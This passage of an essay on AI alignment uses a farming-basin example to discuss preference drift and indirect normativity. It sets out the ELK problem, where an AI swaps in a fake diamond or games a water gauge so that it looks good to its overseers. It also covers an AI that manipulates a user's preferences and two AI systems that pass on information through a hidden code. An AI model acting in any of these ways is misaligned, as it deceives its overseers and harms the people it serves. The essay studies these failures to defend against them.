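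Once the aims are stated, the farmers have to decide how much wheat cooperation is worth. Splitting that question leads to smaller questions of the same kind, such as whether avoiding one summer's quarrel is worth ten tonnes. Nobody can settle these by walking down to a gate and trying it. Prover–estimator debate treats the person's answer to the last question as correct, but the theorem doesn't determine whose answer to use if two farmers disagree. The argument would also be unstable if the options were nearly equal, since a slight change in one weight could reverse the verdict.

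Researchers could still test part of this. They could give people the records of an old irrigation reform up to the day of the decision, let some of them use AI helpers, and compare each group's verdict with what people who lived under the reform said about it twenty years later. If the group with helpers came closer, assistance would have made people better at predicting which institutions later residents approve of. But the later residents may have been wrong to approve, or, as Bowles warned, the reform may have changed what they wanted.

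## Can people recognise a good goal they could not have stated?

The farmers never listed cooperation among their aims, but many of them might realise they care about it as soon as somebody mentions the yearly meeting. An old argument suggests this should be impossible. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates admits he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he doesn't know at all what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Haslanger's handout for philosophy students at MIT, *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, also gives Socrates' version of the puzzle, in which people cannot search for what they know, because they have no need to, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

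Socrates answers with a story in which the soul learned everything before birth, so learning is only remembering. To demonstrate, he asks a boy with no training in geometry to find a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the sides, sees that this quadruples the area, and after more questions accepts a square drawn on the diagonal of the original.

The boy could not have said which line to use, but he understood "twice the area", so he could test each suggestion without remembering the answer from a previous life. Virtue is harder to recognise because neither Socrates nor Meno has a test for it. The farmers also have no test for a good way of sharing a river.

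### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that people often recognise things without being able to state a test for them. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*. People recognise a friend's face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking.

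Polanyi also cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People began to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but they named the wrong ones when asked which syllables came before a shock.

Polanyi believed that nobody could solve Meno's puzzle without appealing to this tacit knowledge. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (Cambridge University Press, online 2022) argues that the puzzle, as Polanyi states it, is easy to escape without it. The example of the boy and his square supports that argument, since a stated test was enough for him. Tacit knowledge matters more to the farmers, who have no stated test.

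But Polanyi's examples also show how people acquire this knowledge. He says that medical students can learn a disease's symptoms from a textbook, but that this is useless until they have practised at the bedside. An expert who classifies new insects needs many years of practice. In the experiment with syllables, people could tell from each shock whether they had been right to expect one.

An older farmer may sense from the mood of a meeting that a quarrel is coming, because she has sat through forty meetings and seen what followed. But she has never seen what happens to a basin after thirty years of automatic gates. If the plan makes her uneasy, she may have noticed a real danger or may just dislike what is unfamiliar, and she may not be able to tell which. Her tacit knowledge is therefore more useful for noticing that a plan threatens something she already values than for judging a way of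 life that nobody has tried.

### Standards that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants judged a model's attempts to pick out names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool used their marks to choose automatic checks for the rest. Participants needed criteria to do this, but they discovered what their criteria were by marking outputs, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

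Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of mistake they had not thought of. This is good evidence that people can recognise faults they could not have listed.

The same five people also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every item on the model's list to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items. If the model had listed only proper nouns, they would presumably have kept the stricter rule. Farmers who read draft rules to find out what they want could loosen their criteria in the same way. If an AI showed them fifty sets of rules and none gave every farm a say, they might decide that they had only ever wanted a say for most farms.

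Shankar and colleagues call both kinds of change criteria drift. They doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria were adapting to the model's output. They also question whether a correct set of marks exists for a tool to learn. Their sessions lasted at most an hour and a quarter, so this is a conjecture. Some later tools treat drift as normal. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) has people revise the policy a model follows along with their criteria for judging it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also draws criteria from examples, but points out that somebody must still combine those criteria into rules that cover every case.

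Experts judging work in their own field are not very consistent either. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea both times without telling them. The reliability of their overall ratings for that idea was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement with their earlier ratings. On a ten-point scale, one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The importance the researchers gave each criterion, such as originality or clarity, did not change significantly.

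This matters for anyone who trains an AI on people's first answers. Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. But the rating of the repeated idea had risen by 0.44 points, although the idea itself was unchanged. After they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the earlier ones (95 per cent confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

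Zhang and colleagues conclude that scientists' standards drift, but their evidence for a general shift is weak. The rise of 0.44 points could be chance, and much of the movement in scores may come from slight randomness in people's answers. The farmers could still use the method by scoring their present rules again each time they score new ones. If the score for the present rules rises, something other than those rules has changed.

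People's standards may also change for reasons unrelated to learning. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to reward long answers and many references, whether or not the references were credible. They also merged separate criteria into a general impression.

Some preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reviews research in which people chose one option but scored the other higher, or chose differently when a 90 per cent survival rate was described as a 10 per cent death rate. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers shifted the preferences people expressed just by changing the question. Answers that vary can still be informative. If a farmer favours the meeting in three of the four ways she is asked, she probably has a weak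 preference for it, but an AI that asks only once could mistake it for a strong one.

### Wanting what is available

Grading takes an hour or a few weeks, but an institution can influence people for decades. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which change to fit what is possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that Elster means specifically an unconscious change that relieves the pain of wanting what one can't have. Other writers use the term for adjusting to circumstances more generally.

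Elster's argument is a problem for judging institutions by how satisfied people are. The fox would have been better off with the grapes, however contented he becomes without them. And if preferences could adapt without limit, people would end up satisfied with any design, so their satisfaction would not help in choosing one.

Adaptation is not always self-deception. A singer who gives up on the opera and comes to love teaching may have found something better. One way to test for self-deception is to make the lost option available again. If the farmers' children revived the yearly meeting and people were glad to come, their earlier indifference was probably sour grapes. If people tried it for several years and stopped coming, they may have outgrown it. The trial would be unfair, though, if nobody remembered how to run a meeting.

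### Choosing an experience nobody has had

People can also face a choice about something they have never experienced. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines being invited to become a vampire. A person could know everything a human can know about vampires and still not know what being one is like. Friends who have accepted may recommend it, but they are now judging it as vampires.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* separates two effects of transformative experiences. Tasting durian fruit for the first time teaches people what it is like and how much they value it. Becoming a parent can also change what they care about most, and they can't learn in advance from other parents what they will be like afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* traces part of the idea to Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued in 2006 that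 big decisions of this kind are not subject to rationality.

Paul's problem is less serious for water rules than for the choice to become a vampire. A farmer can want the lowest farms to have water in August without knowing how life with the gates would feel. The problem affects the part of the objective that concerns how people live together, and it is greatest for a design that would change how they live together completely.

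People can still move towards a value gradually, by acting for its sake before they fully grasp it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. A newcomer to the basin might attend the meetings because neighbours she respects seem to get something from them. At first she could say only roughly what that was, but each year she might understand it better and could decide whether to continue. This weakens Meno's puzzle, because she partly knows what she is looking for. It also suggests introducing an unfamiliar institution in stages, with a real chance to stop at each one. The farmers would have no such chance if they installed all the gates in one summer.

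### Weighing present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, has studied how people should choose when their values will change. One possible method is to average the scores that present and future selves would give. Suppose that today's farmers would score the automatic gates 3 out of 10 and a plan that keeps the meeting 7. After five years with the gates they would score the gates 9, and after five years with the meeting they would still score it 7. If today's scores have a weight of w and the later scores have the rest, then

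gates = 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w

meeting = 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

The gates win if w is less than one third, but the scores do not determine what w should be. The farmers would have to decide how much weight their present values should have relative to the values they would develop because of the gates. They would also have to assume that a 9 in five years means as much as a 9 today.

Another approach is to ignore both selves and ask what the farmers would want if they knew everything relevant. Philosophers have used this idea to define what is good for a person. It is attractive here because it would give the farmers a fixed standard that no one has to write down, and it would correct preferences based on a false forecast.

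A serious objection to such definitions, raised by critics including David Sobel and Connie Rosati, is that some of the relevant knowledge comes only from experience, and one person may be unable to have all of it. A fully informed farmer would have to know what it is like both to rely on her neighbours all her life and to grow up never needing them. If she lived one life after the other, her memories of the first would affect her experience of the second, but if she forgot the first, she could not compare them.

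The farmer may also have no reason to defer to the informed version of herself, since someone who had experienced every possible life might care about very different things. A defender can reply that the informed self should only advise, by saying what she would want if she were about to become the ordinary farmer again. That makes the advice more relevant, but it still depends on the informed self having compared the two lives fairly.

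Gathering more information is still worthwhile. A farmer who learns that the gates jam in silt judges them better than she did before, even if no perfectly informed opinion exists. The objections are reasons not to treat a perfectly informed opinion as an exact target for an AI.

### When the AI can change the preferences it serves

An AI that pursues people's preferences may also influence how those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* illustrates this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and would rate the first exposure at −100. But that exposure would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

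Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this. But if he was already a believer when the AI learned those preferences, it would keep him a believer and convert him back if he ever changed his mind. Initial preferences can also rest on mistaken beliefs about the future. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An AI that followed this ambition would encourage him to keep writing for the rest of his life.

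The paper proposes a cautious rule called unambiguous desirability. Let θ stand for any set of preferences that a person could come to have, and let EU be the expected total of the ratings given by those preferences. An AI's plan passes if

EU(plan, judged by θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing, judged by θ), for every θ

The gates would pass only if today's farmers, farmers who had grown used to the gates and farmers with any other values they might acquire all judged them at least as good as the present rules. This rule would allow some changes, such as a teacher influencing a student who would welcome the influence both beforehand and afterwards. In Bob's case, though, it allows only doing nothing, and in a basin where opinions vary, it might allow no reform.

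The paper also notes that the same ratings can fit very different situations. Bob's ratings could be those of a child who hates the first piano lesson and comes to treasure the rest, and many people would then approve of the influence. So even a complete record of how much people like something before and after may not show which of their preferences to trust.

### Two sets of rules and two satisfied basins

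Suppose two similar basins adopt different rules, A in the first and B in the second. After five years, 80 per cent of farmers in each basin prefer the rules they have lived under, so support for A is 80 per cent in the first basin and 20 per cent in the second. Anyone who had surveyed only one basin would have thought its rules were a success.

A simple model shows why the surveys can't settle which rules are better. Let q be the number of percentage points by which support for A would exceed 50 among people used to neither set of rules. Let a be the number of points that habit adds to A's support in the first basin, and b the number it adds to B's support in the second. Then

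50 + q + a = 80

50 + q − b = 20

Two equations cannot determine three unknowns. Each row in this table fits both surveys exactly.

| Advantage of A without habit (q) | Effect of habit under A (a) | Effect of habit under B (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| −20 | 50 | 10 |

Surveying more farmers would not help, because the problem is not sampling error. A different pattern of answers could help. If 60 per cent of the farmers living under B preferred A, then q would equal 10 + b. Unless living under B had made people like it less, A would have an advantage of at least 10 points that habit could not explain. The survey would still measure only what people prefer, and they could be wrong about how the rules will perform.

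Judges who have lived under both sets of rules would provide better evidence. The players who voted on DeepMind's sharing rule had tried both alternatives, but only for minutes. A larger test could have half of the canal's branches use A for five years and then B, and the other half use B first. If each half preferred whichever rules it had tried last, the farmers would have learned little about which were better. If 70 per cent of both halves preferred A, the order could not explain the result.

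This trial would take ten years, and trying one set of rules first might make the other work less well. If A ended the habit of clearing channels together, B would do worse after A than before it. But the farmers would learn something important from that difference, because it would show that A was hard to undo. People who had moved between the two basins could give an opinion sooner, although some may have moved because they disliked the rules they left.

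The farmers could also look for reasons that people accept both before and after the change. They might write down today that good rules keep the lowest farms supplied in a dry year and let neighbours settle a dispute within a week. If they still accept those reasons after five years, and the gates satisfy them, the case for the gates doesn't depend on their new tastes. A reason such as "The meetings were always a waste of an evening" gives weaker support if only people used to the gates believe it. Zhang and colleagues found that priorities stayed stable over a few weeks, which gives some hope that shared reasons exist, but only over that period. This approach would also exclude anything valuable that people could learn only by living under the new rules, and an AI might have persuaded the farmers of the reasons in the first place.

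Complaints that persist can be especially informative. If people have come to like the gates in most ways but still complain after ten years that nobody answers when a channel floods, they have had plenty of time to get used to the problem and haven't. Evaluators could learn less about the gates from the same complaint in the first month, since people often dislike a change at first. Silence is much weaker evidence than a lasting complaint, because people may have stopped wanting what they lost or may see no point in complaining. The evaluators should therefore also ask farmers who have left the basin and check whether complaints ever lead to repairs. Waiting for the next generation to decide would not by itself remove the difficulty, since its members would have grown up under one set of rules or the other.

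## Can the judgement be left to wiser future people?

The farmers could tell the AI to aim at whatever they themselves would want if they knew more and had longer to think, instead of waiting for the next generation to judge the rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. People specify a process for finding the goal, and the AI works out what the process would conclude and acts on it.

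### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known version comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

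Extrapolating Fred's volition is easy here because he lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who must say how a powerful AI should behave. Fred would first need years of education, and different possible Freds would probably reach different answers after it. Today's Fred might not even recognise these educated Freds as himself.

Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a conclusion to the person as they are now. The distance is short if a farmer would turn against the gates as soon as she heard that they jam in silt, and long if she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. An extrapolation can also have spread, if it does not settle on one answer, or muddle, if the person's wishes contradict each other.

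For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should begin by acting on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals, and had matured together for longer. It should act only where these wishes agree. A strong, clear wish among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent, so the majority would not always prevail.

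The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. In the river example, the farmers' distant future selves could warn them against the gates but could not impose a strange new scheme on them.

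Yudkowsky does not say how to carry out the extrapolation, which he calls "something complicated". Christiano (2012) tried to define such a process exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Roughly, the AI's designers would record how a person responds to many inputs and define that person as the simplest model that fits the record. They would then describe an imaginary situation in which this model has a powerful computer and as much time as it needs to think. The AI's goal would be whatever the model finally produced. Nobody would have to run the whole process, because the AI could act on its best estimate of the result.

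Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Bostrom (2014) called coherent extrapolated volition a candidate for the best solution, but thought such candidates might be so hard to implement that people should also look for less ideal solutions.

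Even a perfect calculation might not reveal what Fred wants now. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist, who cares about an abstract question in mathematics. Education could turn the first into the second, but that would replace his original wishes rather than reveal them. This is close to the philosophers' objection that a fully informed person may care about very different things.

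### A diamond that only looks safe

Any of these processes would also need true information about the futures under consideration, because an AI could otherwise choose one that only looks good to the people judging it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many sensors and machines.

One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People watch the forecast videos and say which ones they like. The AI learns to predict their judgements and searches for plans whose videos they would like. This lets people benefit from plans too complicated for them to follow. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, also produces a good video.

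To forecast that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the picture in front of the camera, so its calculations must contain the information that something is wrong. Christiano and his co-authors want to extract this information by training a second part, the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can only train the reporter on cases where they know the answer. They might use simple plans by a weak AI, whose attempts at tampering are obvious, and hope that the reporter goes on to answer truthfully about complicated plans. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

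- **The direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The predictor might keep track of what is at every point in space, for example, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "out of the country". The translator finds where the diamond is and chooses the matching description.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

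Both answer correctly whenever people can tell what happened. They differ only when people would be fooled, and those cases are missing from the training data because nobody can label them reliably. If people label some cases wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, which copies their mistakes.

The farmers could have the same problem with a water gauge. Suppose an automatic system learns to hold a small pool around the gauge at the bottom of the canal, so the gauge shows plenty of water while the fields beyond it are dry. The farmers labelled training data only for seasons when they had walked the fields or could easily interpret the readings. A reporter that had learned to predict the farmers' beliefs would have matched every label, but would now report that the lowest farms have enough water.

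One way to get better data is to have a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the others. She knows what she did, so she can label tricks that they would miss. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of, and she uses number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will believe that nothing is wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer will now fail in training.

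But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would catch everything the operator tried but still miss a trick that no human could have thought of. Christiano and his co-authors raise the same objection to AI assistance, including debate. Assistance makes the observer better informed, but the reporter can still learn to predict what that observer would believe.

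They reject a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that will still work on AI systems much more capable than people. Their examples therefore show that training cannot guarantee a truthful reporter, but not that an ordinary AI would learn the human simulator. In fact, they find it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer.

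### The prize and the research since

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample the Center had published so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. The Center described a new counterexample for each family of winning proposals.

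The most common winning idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help another AI with a task, such as reconstructing the predictor's calculations. The hope was that true answers would be the most useful. However, the two AI systems could develop a code. If people don't know what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can use its answers about that to pass on other information. Designers can forbid irrelevant questions, but people may also be unable to tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, so the code could use that answer too.

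Sam Marks suggested looking for sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody watching the video can see it happen. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then say the diamond is safe. A direct translator would give almost the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened.

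This would help if similar events always produced similar calculations in the predictor. But the predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that completely alters the meaning. Then the direct translator's answers, too, could change sharply after a small change in the calculations.

Other entrants proposed training the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping it would extrapolate from them to the truth. This resembles asking what increasingly wise farmers would say. The Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge only somewhat more careful than any in the training data. If that judge still missed some kinds of tampering, nothing in the training would teach the reporter to report them.

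When the Alignment Research Center published its 2021 report, it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. The Center has since moved to more basic questions. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, describes a plan to analyse an AI's internal workings, rather than test it on examples, to estimate how often it will cause a catastrophe. If a set of gates fails disastrously in one season in a million, a simulation of 1,000 random seasons has a 99.9 per cent chance of showing no such failure. The researchers hope to find the failure in the structure of the control program without seeing it happen.

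For one simple type of neural network, the Center has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs, at least on average over networks with random settings. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and the researcher says the Center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving such structure. The Center has mostly paused work on a detector for outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, which would catch the vault's fake diamond. The researcher cannot explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at the Center can.

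According to the same account, the most neglected part of the Center's work is the question of what to align an AI to. The account favours a modest form of indirect normativity, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps her learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to her future self. The researcher expects it will be years before the Center can test techniques for this.

### Choosing whom to trust tomorrow

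Christiano and his co-authors had sketched a version of that idea in an appendix to the 2021 report. They assume that someone has solved the problem of the vault, so an AI answers plain factual questions truthfully. They call this narrow elicitation. Such an AI can tell people whether the happy residents in a video are real or actors, but not how good a plan's effects will be over the next century, because that isn't a plain factual question and people may lack the concepts to understand the answer.

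The appendix therefore asks people an easier question, which is whom they would trust to decide. For one farmer, a simplified version works like this:

1. The AI considers many possible actions, each leading to a different future. The farmer asks it about the people in those futures, including possible versions of herself tomorrow, and chooses the one whose judgement she trusts most. The report calls this person H₁.
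2. H₁ chooses H₂ in the same way. Since H₁ does not exist yet, the AI predicts the choice.
3. H₂ chooses H₃, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

The farmer only has to look at what happened to each candidate over one day, not foresee what the chain will conclude. If one version of her has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably prefer the one who has eaten. She may choose somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks another person is wiser, and a later delegate may choose a machine. According to the report, groups could use the same procedure, so the farmers could choose among possible versions of their assembly.

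In Yudkowsky's terms, the chain replaces one long-distance extrapolation with many short ones. Fred could recognise himself after one more day of lessons, even though he could not recognise the educated man he might become in twenty years.

An AI could not predict in detail what people will think after thousands of handovers, but Christiano and his co-authors argue that it needs to predict very little. Whatever the later delegates want, they will be unhappy if they have lost the power to act on it. So the AI should keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and let them decide how to use these once they know what they want.

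This strategy depends on several assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI does all this. People must be content to have the AI provide the basics and postpone the hard questions. The AI must be able to reason about what people want and what future people will say, and the people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

The farmers' situation casts some doubt on these assumptions. With a drought coming, they can't postpone every decision about water. They could adopt temporary rules for the summer and decide about the gates later, but they will be able to return to the old system only if somebody keeps holding the yearly meeting and teaching newcomers how to clear the channels, perhaps for decades, in case the last delegate turns out to value cooperation. An AI that preserved money and water but let these practices lapse would already have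 made part of the decision.

### Changes that nobody notices

A farmer can ask whether the person she will be tomorrow has eaten or been hurt, but she may be unable to find out whether a clever conversation has changed what that person will want in ten years. Narrow elicitation doesn't help, because it only separates explanations that people can understand from everything else, so it cannot distinguish chance from a plan that works for reasons they don't understand.

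The report's example is a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years after watching it, a man decides to devote his life to making paperclips. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. If the AI judges success by his final opinion, it has no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

Christiano and his co-authors propose comparing him with the people he might have become. Before he watches anything, he has no strong preference among the many advertisements he could see. In almost all the resulting futures, he thinks a world full of paperclips would be bad. Suppose there are 1,000 such futures, and he rates the paperclip plan at 100 in one of them and −10 in each of the others. His average rating is −9.89, so the AI rejects the plan without anyone having to detect the manipulation.

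It might be easier for the AI to make people satisfied than to do what they want. To prevent this, the report separates the person who judges a future from the people who live in it. If the AI fills a future with people who are pleased by everything, their pleasure does not improve its score, because someone outside that future does the scoring.

Both defences are only sketches. The average can give the wrong answer when good judgement needs unusual conditions. For example, people can think clearly only in a narrow range of atmospheres, so averaging over every possible mixture of gases might favour the opinions of people whom bad air had slowly driven mad. The report proposes giving more weight to futures that resemble the conditions people are adapted to. The AI must also work out what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently, and the report says this may remain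 an open problem even if narrow elicitation works.

Averaging has a further weakness that matters more for institutions. Manipulation is rare because someone has to choose the right advertisement out of a great many, so averaging works against it. But growing up with an institution commonly affects how people judge it, without anyone planning this. Suppose the gates and the meeting look equally good to the farmers today. People who live with the gates will later rate them at 9 and the meeting at 5, and people who live with the meeting will give the opposite ratings. If 80 of the 100 futures in the average have gates, the gates score 8.2 and the meeting 5.8. If 80 have the meeting, the scores are reversed, so the average depends mainly on which futures the AI includes.

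Outside judges would not be neutral either. A judge may have different preferences from everyone in the future being judged, which the report lists as one of several serious complications.

### A hundred handovers

Small mistakes can also build up along the chain. If each delegate passes on the farmer's values faithfully with probability f, and nobody repairs a mistake, the values survive n handovers with probability fⁿ.

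| Chance that each handover is faithful | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A chain of daily handovers lasting thirty years has about 11,000 links. Even if each handover had a 99.99 per cent chance of being faithful, only about a third of such chains would stay faithful to the end.

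These figures are too pessimistic if later delegates can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose each handover has a 1 per cent chance of sending the chain off course, and a chain that is off course has a 10 per cent chance of recovering at each step. In the long run, the chain will be on course 91 per cent of the time. Recovery is likely for mistakes of fact, because a delegate who wrongly believes that the gates never jam will eventually see one jam. But a delegate whose values have changed may see nothing to correct, and will probably choose a successor who agrees with her.

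The calculation also counts every change as a loss. But if the farmer learns something and changes her mind for a good reason, the chain has worked as intended. Nobody has a way to count only the bad changes, so the calculation shows how sensitive the chain is to small errors, not how likely it is to fail.

Christiano and colleagues accept the risk as reasonable and more or less unavoidable. They point out that people already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and that people's hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on an equally long series of small steps. They say it is not at all clear that these steps lead somewhere good, but that the question is basically the same without AI.

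This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ordinary life is a safe alternative. But ordinary life gives the farmer only one tomorrow, while the AI lets her pick her favourite from many. She may favour a candidate because he is wise or because she has overrated him, and the more widely the AI searches, the more likely it is that she has overrated him. The next delegate also chooses a favourite, so each step in the chain selects for approval. A footnote in the report recognises that the chosen person may be unusually likely to choose badly, and suggests trusting a random member of a group instead. That would limit the danger but give up some of the benefit of choosing.

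### Handing moral decisions to AI

Some people think the hardest decisions would be better left to AI systems than to wiser humans. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), while visiting Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. These systems would reason carefully about moral philosophy and change their values when they found good arguments. They would follow objective moral truths if any exist, and otherwise look for a compromise among the values that people would hold after reflection.

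One reason to let AI decide is that almost every past society did things that people now consider appalling, so ours probably makes serious moral errors too. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. AI advice alone would not be enough, because people might ignore it. For example, most people would probably not care much if an AI told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered enormously.

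The stakes also depend on questions that philosophers have not settled. According to totalism, a population is better if its total welfare is higher. According to critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. If a thousand people each have a welfare of 1, their total is 1,000 under totalism, but with a threshold of 2, each life counts as −1 and the total is −1,000. Filling space with such lives would therefore be extremely good according to totalism and extremely bad according to this critical-level theory.

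Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on a reasonable compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one. If nobody used moral values to guide the future, it would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 per cent of the best. If these guesses are right, handing over looks attractive even when it will probably fail. Suppose the best future is worth 100, the unguided one 1 and a failed handover 0. Handing over is then better if its chance of success is more than 1 per cent. But this threshold depends heavily on how bad a failure would be. If a failed handover is as bad as the best future is good (−100), the chance of success has to be over 50 per cent.

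The essay proposes strict conditions to make failure less likely. Before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the AI systems are not secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and should not want to make their current values permanent. They should have a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company, and should be better at philosophy than the best humans. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing this last condition by surveying professional philosophers and building benchmarks.

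These tests again require people to judge work that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog compares human control over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. A beginner can see that Carlsen wins even if she can't follow his reasoning, but ethics has no such result. Running a company well shows that an AI is competent, but not that it is right about population ethics. Philosophers can tell whether an argument is original and well made, yet they disagree about the conclusions, so the survey has no agreed answers to check the AI against. Asked how people would know whether the AI had found an objective truth or only something it liked, Bentham's Bulldog answers that they could ask the AI, once they were confident of its philosophical skill.

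The essay also says that people will eventually know whether an AI shares their aims, since in 500 years they will either know or be dead. The man and his paperclips are a counterexample. Something could change what people want and leave them alive, comfortable and sure that all is well.

Many readers will object that a handover takes political power away from people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that most future minds may be digital, so letting only humans hold power could exclude far more beings than it protects. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what happened in the rest of space. The comparison with elected representatives is weak, because voters can remove a government at the next election. The essay suggests a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early, but people would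 have to notice that something was wrong and still want to use that process.

To prevent one company from seizing power, governments could act only on plans that AI systems from several companies all endorse. This would protect well against a system built to serve its owner, but less well against a mistake that all the systems had learned from similar training data.

Bentham's Bulldog's strongest point may be that, over thousands of years, human values will drift towards whatever spreads most easily unless somebody fixes them permanently. Few people today would be glad if the ancient Egyptians had fixed theirs. If the future will seem strange in any case, it is better for careful reasoning to shape it. But this argument supports reflection in general, including by a slow chain of human delegates with AI advisers. Bentham's Bulldog rejects such arrangements as a permanent solution because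 humans are slow and would block the changes that matter most.

The essay notes that people have already accepted the moral changes they least minded, so the errors left for an AI to correct are likely to be the ones people most want to keep. If so, farmers would tend to dislike a wiser AI's most valuable advice. They would also dislike advice from an AI with strange or mistaken values, and could not tell the two AIs apart by how wrong their advice seemed. Yudkowsky's rule for distant future selves would let either AI warn the farmers against a plan but not impose one. Bentham's Bulldog would reply that a power to say no cannot create the enormous good that people refuse to pursue.

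## When is it reasonable to adopt a design nobody fully understands?

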